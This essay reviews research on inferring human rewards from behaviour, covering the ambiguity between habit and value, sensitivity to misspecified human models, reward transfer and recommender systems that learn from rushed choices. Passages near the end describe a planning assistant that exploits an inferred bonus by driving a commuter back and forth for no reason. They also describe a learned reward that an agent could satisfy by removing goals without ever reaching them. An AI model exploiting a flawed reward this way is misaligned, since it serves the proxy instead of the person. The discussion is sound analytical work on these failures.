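Suppose Nora salts her soup before tasting it at home but tastes it first in restaurants. A sensible account is that she wants soup that tastes right, and that the salt shaker on her own table triggers a habit. Scientists often choose the simplest of several explanations that fit equally well, so Armstrong and Mindermann asked whether this rule would select the sensible account. They measured the simplicity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest program that generates both. Three odd pairs are about as simple as any pair can be.

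| Planner | Reward | What the pair implies about Nora |
|---|---|---|
| Returns her actual policy, whatever the reward | Zero for everything | She salts her soup because that is what she does, and nothing matters to her |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does in each situation, 0 for anything else | She always does exactly what she wants |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does in each situation, 0 for anything else | She always does what she wants least |

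Any program for a planner and its reward also yields the policy, since one can run the planner on the reward. So no pair can be much simpler than the policy, and each pair in the table is just the policy plus a few lines of code. Simplicity also doesn't determine the sign of a reward. If we reverse both the planner and the reward in the sensible account, Nora wants bad soup and is hopeless at getting it, and the program is only two minus signs longer.

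The first row of the table describes the value-free person of the debate. This is a stronger position than Hayden and Niv's, since they never claim that nothing matters to people. But the hard-coded planner in that row fits any other reward equally well, so Nora could salt her soup without consulting a value and still be happier with less salt. The second row describes an as-if reward.

Leibo and colleagues prefer their theory partly because it needs no reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann's result weakens this argument for learning policies. By their measure of simplicity, an account without rewards will be among the simplest for any creature, even one that calculates the value of every option, so its simplicity is not evidence that people act without a reward function.

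Armstrong and Mindermann argue for one part of the result, that the sensible account is more complex than the three odd ones, but don't prove it. A sensible account has to specify the size of each bias, and biases are irregular. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. But the length of a program also depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the right account is a single character. The conjecture is plausible, but the problem doesn't depend on it, because in any reasonable language the account with both signs reversed is about as simple as the right one.

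### What the theorem leaves open

People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation. They call these beliefs about which rewards are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like "normative assumptions". The assumption that people rarely aim for what they like least would exclude the third row of the table, and the assumption that people care how their food tastes would exclude the first. Armstrong and Mindermann hope a few such assumptions would let an algorithm infer the rest from data.

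Another way to separate habit from value is to examine how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a strong hand who calls the bet of an opponent who has been betting confidently. She may want his money and expect to win because of her cards, or she may want to flatter him by losing and expect to lose because he seems sure of himself. The two rewards are exact opposites, but they produce the same call. Anyone who could read her algorithm would see whether it estimates her chances of winning from the cards and calls when those chances are good, or estimates them from his manner and calls when they are bad.

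Reading the brain's algorithm helps only if we know what its parts represent, and nobody has labelled them. Even the researchers who stimulated value cells in monkeys first had to assume a planner to find those cells, because they inferred the monkeys' values from their choices.

### How much a wrong planner costs

The observer can remove the ambiguity that the theorem describes by assuming a planner, and Chan and colleagues found that a bias can even help if the observer knows it exactly. But the observer will never have a perfect model of a real person, so he needs to know how much a small error in the planner matters.

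*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) first gives a discouraging result. When actions vary continuously, as in turning a steering wheel, the assumed planner can be almost exactly right in every situation and still lead to a huge error in the inferred reward. In the paper's example, someone picks a number between 0 and 1, and an observer wants to know whether she prefers low or high numbers. He sees her pick 1 and concludes that she prefers high ones. In fact she prefers low numbers but greatly overestimates the value of options very close to 1. The range she overestimates is so narrow that her policy is otherwise almost identical to the one he assumed.

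This construction puts the bias exactly where the data happen to be, and Hong and colleagues think that real biases are unlikely to do so. Under two further assumptions they proved a reassuring bound:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × average error in the planner

The error in the planner is the average difference between the assumed and actual probabilities of actions, measured by KL divergence. Halving this error halves the upper limit on the squared error in the reward. The constant c measures how sharply the probability of an action peaks as the reward varies.

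One assumption is that a single reward function fits the data best. The other, strong log-concavity, implies that as some part of the reward increases, the probability of an action can rise and then fall but can't fall and then rise. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla when chocolate gets better. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates this intuitive assumption, where going up is best when the unknown reward is low or high but not in between.

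The researchers tested the relationship on simulated people who were short-sighted, still learning or wrong about the effects of their actions. They also recorded ten people playing *Lunar Lander*, a video game in which players land a spacecraft. The players misjudged gravity and tended to crash before they had moved far enough sideways. An algorithm that assumed near-perfect play would therefore misjudge where the players were trying to land. The error in the inferred landing site shrank without sudden jumps as the researchers made the assumed planner behave more like the real players.

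These tests are encouraging, but each had only one unknown number, such as the position of the landing pad. The researchers could also improve the planner steadily because they knew what the players were trying to do. An error that grows gradually can still be too large. Ignoring Nora's coffee habit shifted the inferred value of coffee by exactly the size of the habit, which was enough to reverse her inferred preference.

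Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors in the observer's model of behaviour are harmless. An observer who wrongly assumes Boltzmann rationality will still infer a reward with the right best policy if, in every situation, the person's most frequent action is the one with the highest action value. By this standard, a habit is harmless unless it is strong enough to make a worse action the most common one. If the observer also needs to rank all the other policies correctly, the only harmless error is a wrong β. If the observer assumes perfectly optimal behaviour, no error is harmless.

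In a later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure how much damage misspecification does. They object to Hong and colleagues' method of comparing rewards by the distance between their numbers. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 changes the numbers enormously without changing the person's preferences. Reversing the sign of a very small reward reverses every preference, though the numbers hardly change. Skalse and Abate's own measure runs from 0, when two rewards rank all policies the same way, to 1, when the rankings are opposite.

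By this measure, an arbitrarily small change in the observed policy can turn the inferred reward into almost its exact opposite. This can happen when someone chooses nearly evenly. If Nora cooks stew on 51 evenings in 100, an observer infers that she prefers it, but if he counts 49, he infers the reverse. The mistake harms her little if she hardly cares whether she eats stew, but more if she has a strong preference and chooses erratically. The observer can't tell these cases apart unless he knows β.

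Small errors about how much a person discounts the future can do similar damage. Suppose an observer assumes Nora's discount factor is 0.9 and infers a reward of −89 for cooking tonight and 104 for leftovers tomorrow. These rewards fit her behaviour perfectly, because they give stew an action value of −89 + 0.9 × 104 = 4.6, as in the original example, and toast is still worth 3.8. But if her real discount factor is 0.89, an assistant that combined it with the inferred rewards would value stew at 3.56 and toast at 3.78, so it would make toast for someone who prefers stew. Published estimates of how much people discount the future differ by far more than 0.01. Skalse and Abate proved a similar result for small errors about where actions lead.

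Hong and colleagues, by contrast, proved that an error in the discount factor has a limited effect. Both results are correct, because Skalse and Abate consider the worst case over all possible rewards, including −89 for cooking and 104 for leftovers, while Hong and colleagues' assumptions rule out several rewards fitting equally well. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards might avoid the problem, provided the true reward is still among them. The assumption that nobody finds cooking that terrible and leftovers that wonderful is reasonable, but it is again normative, and it does not exclude an ordinary habit that looks like an ordinary preference.

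### Learning the planner from examples

Researchers can try to learn a planner instead of writing one by hand. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, used a neural network that approximates planning. In one version, they trained it on policies paired with the rewards that had produced them. Given a new policy, the algorithm adjusted its estimate of the reward until the network's output matched that policy.

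Learning the planner could give better estimates of the reward than assuming the wrong planner. But the network planned less accurately than an exact calculation, and this worsened the estimates much more than learning the planner improved them. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, algorithms would need a middle ground between learning from data and using what psychologists know about biases.

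*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to predict reward directly from behaviour, without a planner. For each training task, the network receives examples of behaviour and a set of states labelled with their true rewards. It then predicts the rewards for a new task from behaviour alone. For every type of biased agent in the benchmark that Shah and colleagues used, it recovered nearly all the available reward and did at least as well as the learned planner.

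The method can even learn from behaviour that doesn't attempt the task. In one test, a simulated robot arm reached towards the place where an object should go, without picking anything up. A robot trained on the inferred rewards moved the object 82 percent of the way to the goal on average, compared with 90 percent for one trained on the true rewards. Methods that imitated the gestures made no progress.

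Schwarzer and colleagues proved that, with enough data and a suitable network, the inferred reward approaches the average of the rewards that could explain the behaviour, weighted by their probability. This estimate is as accurate as the behaviour allows, but it may still be inaccurate. If a habit leads people with different preferences to act identically, the method will infer the same average reward for all of them. The method also assumes that people behave the same way in training and in use, and it needs many labels. The gesture test used 1,280 tasks with 10,000 labelled states each. In a version with misleading demonstrations, cutting this to 80 tasks with 100 labelled states each reduced progress to 2 percent.

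The labels came from a simulator, which can't supply them for a real person. Researchers can set people tasks with known goals, such as landing a spacecraft or earning points for money, and learn how they typically fall short. But Nora has no ten-year habits in an hour-long experiment, so she may fall short differently there than in her kitchen. Schwarzer and colleagues suggest estimating rewards from people's ratings, stated preferences or facial expressions, but leave open how to do it. A network trained on ratings would learn to predict what Nora would say about her soup, while one trained on facial expressions would learn how much she seems to enjoy it. Researchers choosing between them must decide which counts as her value, so they still make a normative assumption, now through their choice of labels.

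### Observations that could break the tie

An observer who accepts some normative assumptions can look for evidence that separates habit from value. Four kinds of observation would help in the case of the soup.

| Observation | If Nora salts from habit | If Nora salts because she wants salt |
|---|---|---|
| She knows the soup is already too salty | She salts it anyway | She leaves it alone |
| She eats at a friend's house, with no shaker on the table | She rarely thinks of salt | She asks for it |
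| How quickly she decides | Quick decisions favour salt more than slow ones do | Quick and slow decisions favour salt equally |
| She considers what she did | She would rather have tasted it first | She stands by it |

The first observation is a devaluation test, if we assume that nobody wants soup that is too salty. The second is harder to interpret, because she may be too polite to ask for salt, or her friend's soup may need less of it than her own. The shaker may also not be the only cue, since Bao and colleagues note that potentially any internal or external event can trigger a habit.

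Response times can show how strong a preference is. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, use a drift-diffusion model, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a boundary for one option or the other. The evidence drifts towards the better option at a speed equal to the difference in reward, so people decide faster when one option is much better. If a choice counts as +1 for one option and −1 for the other, the averages over many decisions give

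difference in reward = ½ × (average choice / average response time)

Choices alone reveal little about strong preferences. When two options differ in value by 5, a person picks the better one 99.3 percent of the time, and when they differ by 8, the figure is 99.97 percent. An observer would need hundreds of choices to tell these apart. Response times distinguish them much more clearly, because the average falls from 0.10 to 0.06 in the model's units.

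Sun and colleagues used response times to help a neural network adapt to new people from a few examples. In one test, 42 people chose between pairs of foods. Given 16 choices by people unlike those in its training data, the network predicted further choices with 63 percent accuracy without response times and 71 percent with them. The researchers also proved that choices alone are not enough for a simplified network of this kind, however many it is given. This is a limit of the network, since fitting the Boltzmann rule directly can recover differences in value from enough choices.

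Sun and colleagues assume that reward drives both the choice and its speed, so an observer using their formula would mistake a fast habit for a strong preference. To detect habit, an observer needs a model that includes it, such as Zhang and colleagues' model, in which habit influences quick choices more than slow ones. An observer who finds this pattern in Nora's behaviour has evidence that something other than her present valuation is affecting it. That could be a habit or a sensible expectation, based on past bowls, that the soup will need salt.

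Nora's own verdict could separate these explanations and reveal whether she values the routine itself. But Armstrong and Mindermann warn that people's judgements of their own rationality are unstable. The order of the questions can change how people describe their values. In a study of a gambling puzzle, participants disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. A single answer from Nora is therefore weak evidence, and even a consistent answer helps only if the assistant assumes that she values what she consistently endorses.

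## Whether an as-if reward holds up in new situations

An observer may never learn whether Nora salts her soup from habit or because she wants salt. He could still infer a reward, claim only that she behaves as if she were pursuing it, and judge it by how well it predicts her behaviour. Many economists model people this way, often with good results. But they mostly want to forecast what people will do, whereas an assistant would use the reward to choose actions that the person has never taken.

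### As-if models in economics

Friedman trusted his as-if account of the billiards player because anyone who couldn't somehow get the same results as the geometry wouldn't be an expert. He argued similarly that firms behave as if they calculated how to make the most profit. Managers may decide by habit or even chance, but firms whose decisions happen to be profitable will grow, and the rest will run out of money.

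This selection is a good reason to expect the as-if model of firms to keep working. Most personal routines face no similar selection. A commuter who takes a slow road to work every morning loses some time, but the loss doesn't force her to stop.

Friedman accepted that as-if models have limits. The leaves of a tree grow roughly where they would be if each one sought the most sunlight and could move instantly to any free position. In fact, leaves grow better where there is more light. Both accounts predict where the leaves will be densest, but if someone turns a potted plant around, the as-if account wrongly predicts that the leaves will move at once. Friedman thought the important task was to specify when a model works. For example, the formula for a body falling in a vacuum gives nearly the right time for a ball dropped from a roof, but a very inaccurate one for a feather.

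Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Case for Mindless Economics*, defended a stricter version of this approach. They argued that economic models are only about choices, so evidence about the brain can neither support nor refute them. In their view, economists can use choice data to decide between models that predict different choices, but have no reason to distinguish models that predict the same ones.

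Judging a model by how well it predicts people's choices is a reasonable rule for forecasting petrol sales, but a poor one for designing an assistant. Two models can make the same predictions for every recorded choice but different predictions for a choice nobody has faced yet. An economist can wait to see what people choose. But once an assistant makes the choice for someone, there will be no record of what that person would have chosen.

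### The slow road to work

Suppose a commuter can take either of two roads to work. One takes 20 minutes and the other 12, yet she takes the slow road on 95 percent of days. The observer knows from her other trips that each minute of travel costs her 0.2. He assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 and gives the slow road a bonus to explain why she uses it:

log (0.95 / 0.05) = bonus − 0.2 × (20 − 12)

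The left side is 2.94, so the bonus is 2.94 + 1.6, or about 4.54. At 0.2 per minute, the bonus is worth nearly 23 minutes of her time.

This reward may predict her choices well. If roadworks add 10 minutes to the slow road, it predicts that she will still take that road on 72 percent of days. The prediction is right if she likes the view. It is also right if she takes the road from habit, provided the habit adds a fixed amount to the log-odds and her morning routine still triggers the habit.

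Now an assistant has to drive her to a dentist she has never visited. The direct route takes 15 minutes, and a route along the slow road takes 35. The assistant scores them as

direct route: −0.2 × 15 = −3.0

slow road: −0.2 × 35 + 4.54 = −2.46

and accepts a 20-minute detour to use the road. If she loves the view, this is what she would want, and she would choose the detour herself about 63 percent of the time. If her commute is a habit that a trip to the dentist doesn't trigger, she would choose it only about 2 percent of the time, and the assistant has wasted 20 minutes. The record of her commute is the same in both cases.

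A mistaken belief could also produce that record. If she thinks the fast road takes 35 minutes, perhaps because she once tried it in heavy traffic, she will take the slow road on 95 percent of days even with no bonus for taking it. An assistant could then help her most by telling her the real travel time.

Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, explain why an inferred reward has to meet a stricter standard in new situations. If a robot will bake in the same kitchen where it watched an expert, any reward that leads to the right behaviour there is good enough. In another kitchen, rewards that led to identical behaviour in the first may lead to different behaviour, so the robot's candidate rewards have to include the true one. When evidence conflicts, as when Alice says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake, they recommend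 spreading belief over a wider range of rewards instead of trusting one source.

For the commuter, the assistant could keep two candidates, a bonus of 4.54 and a bonus of zero. The detour leaves her 0.54 better off if the first is right and 4 worse off if the second is, so it is worth taking only if the assistant is at least 88 percent sure that she values the road. The assistant can't get that confidence from a record that fits both explanations equally well.

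### When theory guarantees transfer

Rawat and Rust warn that if engineers infer a self-driving car's reward from city traffic without separating the driver's preferences from the way the city works, the car may drive well there and badly in the countryside. This warning applies even when the demonstrator has no habits.

For example, the reward made from the logarithms of Nora's choice probabilities fits her evening choices perfectly, but it counts the value of tomorrow's leftovers as part of the value of cooking itself. If the fridge broke, this reward would therefore predict as many stews as before, although she would cook far less often.

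In general, for someone who follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 1,

log π(a | s) = r(s, a) + γ × E[V(s′)] − V(s)

Here r is her true reward, γ is the discount factor, V(s) is the value of state s, and E[V(s′)] is the expected value of the state she reaches next. The observer can measure the left side but doesn't know r or V. With ten states and three actions, he has 30 equations and 40 unknowns. Watching her in a second environment adds 30 equations but only ten unknowns, because V changes and r does not, so he then has 60 equations and 50 unknowns. This is why two sufficiently different environments can be enough, as Cao and colleagues proved.

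Later results refine the guarantee. According to Rawat and Rust, Rolland and colleagues proved in 2022 that a reward can transfer to new environments even if the observer can't determine it completely, as long as the training environments have linearly independent transition probabilities. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour showed in 2024 that this condition isn't enough when data are limited. If two kitchens differ only in a slightly higher chance that leftovers spoil, they give nearly the same equations for the reward, and a small error in counting how often someone makes stew becomes a large error in the inferred reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's bound on this error depends on how different the environments are.

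Another approach builds the separation into the learning algorithm. Adversarial IRL (AIRL), which Fu and colleagues introduced in 2018, trains one network to represent the reward and another to represent whatever depends on the environment, then keeps only the first. In one test, the researchers disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot. A policy trained to imitate the original walk failed completely, but a robot trained on AIRL's reward learned to crawl. The proof that AIRL recovers the true reward assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same outcome. It also assumes that the reward depends only on the state, not on the action, which rules out a reward for the act of cooking.

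Economists can sometimes relax such conditions by using an option whose reward they think they know. In a 2026 study of serialised fiction that Rawat and Rust describe, Lee and colleagues assumed that a reader who stops gets a reward of zero from then on. They combined this assumption with AIRL to estimate what reading the next episode was worth. Rawat and Rust cite this study and an earlier one as evidence that models fitted to a control group can accurately predict how people in a field experiment respond to a change. So transfer does work in practice, at least where the assumptions are roughly right.

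All these guarantees assume that the observer has the right planner. They also usually assume rational expectations, meaning that the person has correct beliefs about where actions lead. The commuter who misjudges the fast road violates this assumption. Rawat and Rust mention research on professional tennis players who did not choose the best places to serve, which the researchers attributed to distorted beliefs about the chances of winning. The researchers could identify these beliefs because the reward was obvious, 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. Inferring both the reward and the beliefs is much harder.

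A habit breaks the guarantees in a different way. The theorems require environments that differ in where actions lead, but a habit is exposed only when its trigger changes. The roadworks changed the travel time but not the morning routine. An observer who used them as his second environment would infer the same bonus of 4.54 and take the match as confirmation.

Suppose instead that the commuter spends a month at a friend's house, where the two roads still take 20 and 12 minutes but nothing triggers her habit. If she likes the view, she will still take the slow road on 95 percent of days. If she was acting from habit, she will take it on about 17 percent, and no single reward will fit her choices in both places. An algorithm that must fit one reward to equal numbers of days from each place returns a bonus of 1.84 and predicts the slow road on 56 percent of days in both. A careful observer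 would see from the poor fit that something is wrong with his planner, but an assistant could still plan with that bonus.

### What learned rewards respond to

The theorems describe ideal learners with plenty of data. Experiments with neural networks show what a learned reward may respond to in practice. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, were the first, as far as they knew, to examine learned rewards with methods for interpreting neural networks. In their example, a system watches people drive and sees a dashboard light turn on whenever they brake. It might learn to reward braking when the light is on, although the light has nothing to do with why people brake.

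Their first experiment used a small grid in which an agent earned 1 for reaching a goal square and 0 otherwise. The researchers trained a network on the true rewards, which should be much easier than inferring them from human behaviour. The network predicted the rewards accurately, but it unexpectedly did so by giving about 0 when a goal square was visible and about 1 when none was. This worked because the agent hides the goal when it stands on it. When the researchers erased the goal from the picture, the network gave a reward close to 1, as if the agent had reached it.

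Policies trained on this odd reward still performed well, even in a new grid with two goals. But Michaud and colleagues point out that if the grid contained an object that removed all the goals, an agent maximising the learned reward would go straight to that object and earn no true reward.

Something similar happened in the Atari game *Seaquest*, where the learned reward mostly responded to changes in the score display. When the display was removed, the reward's outputs became much noisier, but a policy trained on them still scored 540, compared with 934 for one trained on the true reward. So a reward that responds to the wrong thing can still be useful in a new setting. Its usefulness depends on whether the new setting offers a way to get the reward without doing the task.

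### Carrying over a reward or a policy

*BC-IRL* (Szot, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) directly compared how well learned rewards and learned policies work in new situations. It first showed that standard IRL methods can overfit to the demonstrations. In a simple task, a point had to reach the centre of a square, and four demonstrations approached the centre from different directions. AIRL learned a reward that was high along the four demonstrated paths and low elsewhere, so an agent that started away from those paths got little guidance.

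Their own method, BC-IRL, adjusts the reward until an agent trained on it acts like the demonstrator. The agent explores during training, so the reward has to guide it in places the demonstrations never covered. In the simple task, BC-IRL learned a reward that rose steadily towards the centre from every side.

The main test used a simulated robot arm that had to move its hand to a target. The researchers gave 100 demonstrations with targets inside a cube 20 cm on each side, then tested with targets in larger cubes. Only about 5 percent of the largest cube lies within the original one. The table gives the success rates.

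| What the robot carried over | 25 cm cube | 40 cm cube | 55 cm cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward from BC-IRL | 100% | 100% | 76% |
| Reward from AIRL | 96% | 94% | 34% |
| Policy from BC-IRL | 94% | 70% | 48% |
| Policy from AIRL | 89% | 57% | 38% |
| Policy from behaviour cloning | 86% | 56% | 35% |

The rewards clearly transferred better to the middle cube. In the largest cube, the reward from BC-IRL did about twice as well as behaviour cloning, but the reward from AIRL did no better than behaviour cloning. Inferring a reward therefore doesn't guarantee better transfer, even when the demonstrator has a simple goal and pursues it competently.

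The comparison also favours the rewards, because a robot that carried over a reward could practise with it in the new setting, whereas one that carried over a policy had to use it immediately. Being able to practise is a real advantage of having a reward, but it explains some of the gap. Copied policies in another form can also generalise better than these did, as ROTE's programs did in new layouts.

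BC-IRL would still treat the commuter's habit as a preference. It evaluates a reward by whether an agent trained on it behaves like the demonstrator, and an agent takes the slow road on most days only if the reward includes a bonus for doing so. The method would, however, spread that bonus more sensibly across unfamiliar roads.

### Tying the reward to an intention

Work since then has tried to make rewards apply to objects and places that the demonstrations never included. Rawat and Rust cite a 2024 study in which rewards inferred from drivers guided a self-driving car well in scenarios it had not met in training. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) uses a language model to guess the intention behind a demonstration. If someone packs a paintbrush for an art class, for example, a learned reward may apply only to paintbrushes. The person would rather have modelling clay than a scrubbing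 brush or a toothbrush, but a system that looks for similar objects might pack the scrubbing brush because it looks like a paintbrush, or the toothbrush because it has a similar name.

GIFT, short for "Generalizing Intent for Flexible Test-Time rewards", shows a language model what the person did alongside what a simple controller would have done in the same scene. The model describes the intention that explains the difference, such as "pack art supplies". When the robot later encounters a new object, such as clay, the language model judges whether it is relevant to that intention. If it is, the system treats the clay as if it were a familiar object, such as a paintbrush, and applies the old reward without retraining. Otherwise, it treats the new object as a distraction.

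Amin and colleagues tested this on four tasks with more than 50 objects that were not in the demonstrations. GIFT had to predict which of two movements the person would prefer. It beat the next best method by 20 percent on packing a bag and filling a drawer, and by 7 percent on two simpler tasks. One of the other methods used the same language model without an inferred intention, so the intention contributed to the improvement. GIFT also chose the clay and other suitable objects in tests with a real robot arm.

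This is good evidence that intentions generalise better than appearances or names, but it doesn't show that GIFT can tell an intention from a habit, because the researchers began each simulated task with an intention they had chosen. One controller they suggest for comparison is a shortest-path planner. In the commuter's case, this planner would take the fast road, and the language model would have to name a high-level intention that explains why she takes the slow one. "She enjoys a scenic drive" is a sensible answer, but a system that relied on it would choose scenic routes for her all over the country.

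Amin and colleagues acknowledge that the language model may choose the wrong level of generality and that GIFT doesn't yet abstain when its inference is uncertain. They suggest having it query the person. A better language model would probably infer intentions more accurately, but if it has to assign an intention to every demonstration, it will also assign one to behavior that is only habit.

### How copying and planning go wrong

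A copied policy usually fails because it reaches a situation its examples don't cover. Suppose a system copies the commuter's driving and takes a wrong turn at 1 percent of junctions. On a route with 50 junctions, it will make at least one wrong turn on about 4 trips in 10. It is then on a street where it has no examples of her driving, so further mistakes become more likely. A system that plans with a reward can work out a new route from wherever it ends up. Copying can also be dangerous, since a car may crash when it has no example to follow. Rawat and Rust report that combining imitation with reinforcement learning led to 38 percent fewer safety failures in challenging driving than imitation alone.

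If the commuter's slow road is only a habit, the two approaches do about equally badly on her way to work. The copied policy adds an average of 7.6 minutes a day and the planned one adds 8, because the planner never takes the fast road, which she took on a few days. The copied policy has little data about other trips. It might repeat her usual first turn out of the drive, or it might have learned to take the slow road only to work. The planner applies the bonus for the slow road to every trip, so it will take any detour of up to 22 minutes to use that road.

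The planner can also find uses for the road that she has never considered. The 20 minutes it takes to drive the full length subtract 4 from her total reward, and the bonus adds 4.54. A self-driving car could therefore increase her total reward by driving her up and down the road on a free afternoon, with nine trips in three hours adding about 4.9. Nothing in her record suggests that she wants this, and even a person who loves the view on the way to work might hate spending an afternoon this way.

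Her choices between the two roads couldn't have ruled this plan out, because they reveal only the difference between the roads' bonuses. The observer set the fast road's bonus to zero. If he had set it to −1 and the slow road's to 3.54, he would have predicted the same choices between the roads, with or without roadworks. But each trip up and down would then lose 0.46, so the car would stay at home. Rawat and Rust note that some predictions hold whatever the observer chooses in such cases, while others depend on the choice. The forecasts of her commute hold either way, but the plan for her free afternoon depends on a number that the observer chose for convenience.

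Hong and colleagues' bound limits the error in an inferred reward, but the harm also depends on how often a plan can exploit that error. If the commuter's bonus should be zero, a single detour makes her worse off by at most 4.54, because the planner wouldn't choose a longer one. An afternoon on the road makes her worse off by 36. A more capable planner would be better at finding such plans, so improving an assistant's planning while keeping the same as-if reward could make it serve her worse.

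## What happens when an AI acts for a person on the strength of habits

Recommender systems already decide what billions of people see, and they learn from behaviour that may be as automatic as the commuter's. In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) tested what such a system learns when people choose without much thought. They studied prejudice because psychologists have found that snap decisions are typically more prejudiced than slow ones and can go against what the person consciously wants. Like Kleinberg and colleagues, they use "preferences" to mean what people choose deliberately.

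### Fast and slow choices

In their model, a user decides whether to click on an item that is worth u to them. The item comes either from someone in the user's own group (g = 0) or from an outsider (g = 1):

P(click) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u × (1 − b × g)))

The bias b is larger when people choose fast. Suppose an item is worth 1, and b is 0.1 for slow choices and 0.4 for fast ones. The user clicks on the item 73 percent of the time if it comes from their own group. If it comes from an outsider, they click 71 percent of the time when choosing slowly and 65 percent when choosing fast. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality and sees only the fast clicks will conclude that the outsider's item is worth 0.6. The formula makes sense only for items the user would like, because when u is negative the bias makes clicks on outsiders' items more likely.

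A recommender can also spread the bias. It predicts clicks from an item's features, so its prediction for each item is roughly the average click rate for similar items. If users are biased against some outsiders' items, the recommender may rank all outsiders' items lower, even for users who don't share the bias.

Agan and colleagues asked 981 Americans to choose four films from a set of 42 and promised them a link to watch one of the four. Each film came with a real review under an invented name that suggested the reviewer's race and gender. The researchers assigned the names at random, so the name gave no information about the film. They told one group that it had only five minutes and showed it a clock counting down in milliseconds. The other group had 15 minutes and a clock that counted in minutes.

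People in the rushed group were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the reviewer shared their race or gender, an increase of 18 percent over the rate for other films. The gap was smaller in the unrushed group, but the paper reports it inconsistently, as 1.4 points in the text and 0.9 in the regression results. The researchers then trained one recommender on rushed choices and another on unrushed choices, and had both rank films for people whose choices they had left out of the training data. The recommender trained on rushed choices ranked films from same-group reviewers 2.7 places above the others, compared with about one place for the recommender trained on unrushed choices.

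A second experiment, with 753 white men, complicates this result. The men favoured their own group by 0.8 points when unrushed and 0.5 when rushed, and neither gap was statistically significant. Yet the recommenders trained on their choices ranked own-group films higher, by 1.9 places after unrushed training and 3.3 after rushed. Agan and colleagues explain that a recommender averages out much of the noise in individual choices, so a bias too small to detect in the choices can show up in the rankings. But the recommenders may also have turned chance differences into a ranking. Since rushing had no measurable effect on these men's choices, the larger gap after rushed training is hard to attribute to more automatic choosing.

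In a third experiment, the researchers showed rushed white men a list ordered either at random or by a recommender trained on rushed choices. The men favoured their own group by 0.8 points with the random list and 4.3 points with the recommender's list. People mostly choose from the top of a list, so a recommender that has learned a slight bias can increase it. If the recommender then retrained on the new choices, it would probably learn a stronger bias.

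Agan (2025) registered a larger follow-up, also titled *Automating Automaticity*, with 1,600 white men in each of two comparisons. The rushed group gets five minutes in one comparison and one minute in the other, because the researchers don't know how much haste makes these choices automatic. Each comparison is large enough to detect a 2.1-point difference in bias between the rushed and unrushed groups, the size of the original effect. The registry lists no results, so the evidence that haste makes people's own choices more biased in this task comes from only one of the two experiments that tested it.

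### The Facebook audits

Agan and colleagues compared two Facebook algorithms to see whether the same thing happens outside the laboratory. News Feed ranks friends' posts, which people scroll through quickly, and People You May Know suggests new friends. In a survey of 300 users, people reported putting more thought into choosing friends than into reacting to posts.

For the US audit, 662 users shared their screens over Zoom and rated how much they wanted to see each friend's post among the first 60 items in their feed. News Feed ranked posts from friends of the user's own race 1.19 places higher than other posts the user wanted equally. A post ranked 1.69 places higher when the user's rating was one standard deviation higher, so sharing the user's race had about the same effect as a 0.7 standard deviation increase in the rating. Users rated posts from the two groups almost equally. Posts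 from friends of the user's own race made up about 45 percent of the posts users most wanted to see and 50 percent of the first ten posts News Feed showed them. About 100 users also showed their recent activity, and 60 percent of the posts they had last reacted to or commented on came from people of their own race.

For People You May Know, the researchers studied 436 of these users and detected no bias. They could rule out an own-group advantage of more than 0.19 places. In India, they studied 200 users and defined the groups by religion, Hindu or Muslim. News Feed ranked own-group posts 1.11 places higher. The estimated effect for People You May Know was about a fifth of a place, but the sample was too small to rule out an advantage of up to 0.84 places.

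Agan and colleagues acknowledge that the two products differ in other ways and that they can't see how either algorithm works. A system that suggests friends might rely heavily on mutual friends, for example, and so learn less from quick reactions. In the audits, users also rated posts on how much they wanted to see them, but rated suggested friends on familiarity. The US and Indian results clearly show that News Feed's rankings departed from what people said they wanted, but only suggest that automatic behaviour was the reason.

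Like Kleinberg and colleagues, the researchers would correct for automatic behaviour by comparing it with slower behaviour. Suppose the log-odds that a user engages with an outsider's post are 0.6 for a quick behaviour, such as pausing over it, and 0.9 for a slower one, such as commenting. The post is then probably worth more than 0.9 to the user, but how much more depends on the bias that remains in the comments.

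### Agents that choose for people

Unlike a recommender, an agent can make the final choice for the user. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had 267 American adults choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs and then write instructions for an AI that would choose for them. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 received a participant's choices and another received their instructions. Both then predicted what the participant would choose in 13 new pairs, and their predictions could determine the participant's bonus.

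The agent with the past choices was right 74 percent of the time, and the agent with the instructions 71 percent. An agent given no information about the participant was right 65 percent of the time, so both kinds of information helped only modestly. Two well-chosen past choices were as useful as the written instructions. The researchers also fitted a standard model of risk aversion with Boltzmann-rational errors, which amounts to IRL, and it was right 75 percent of the time.

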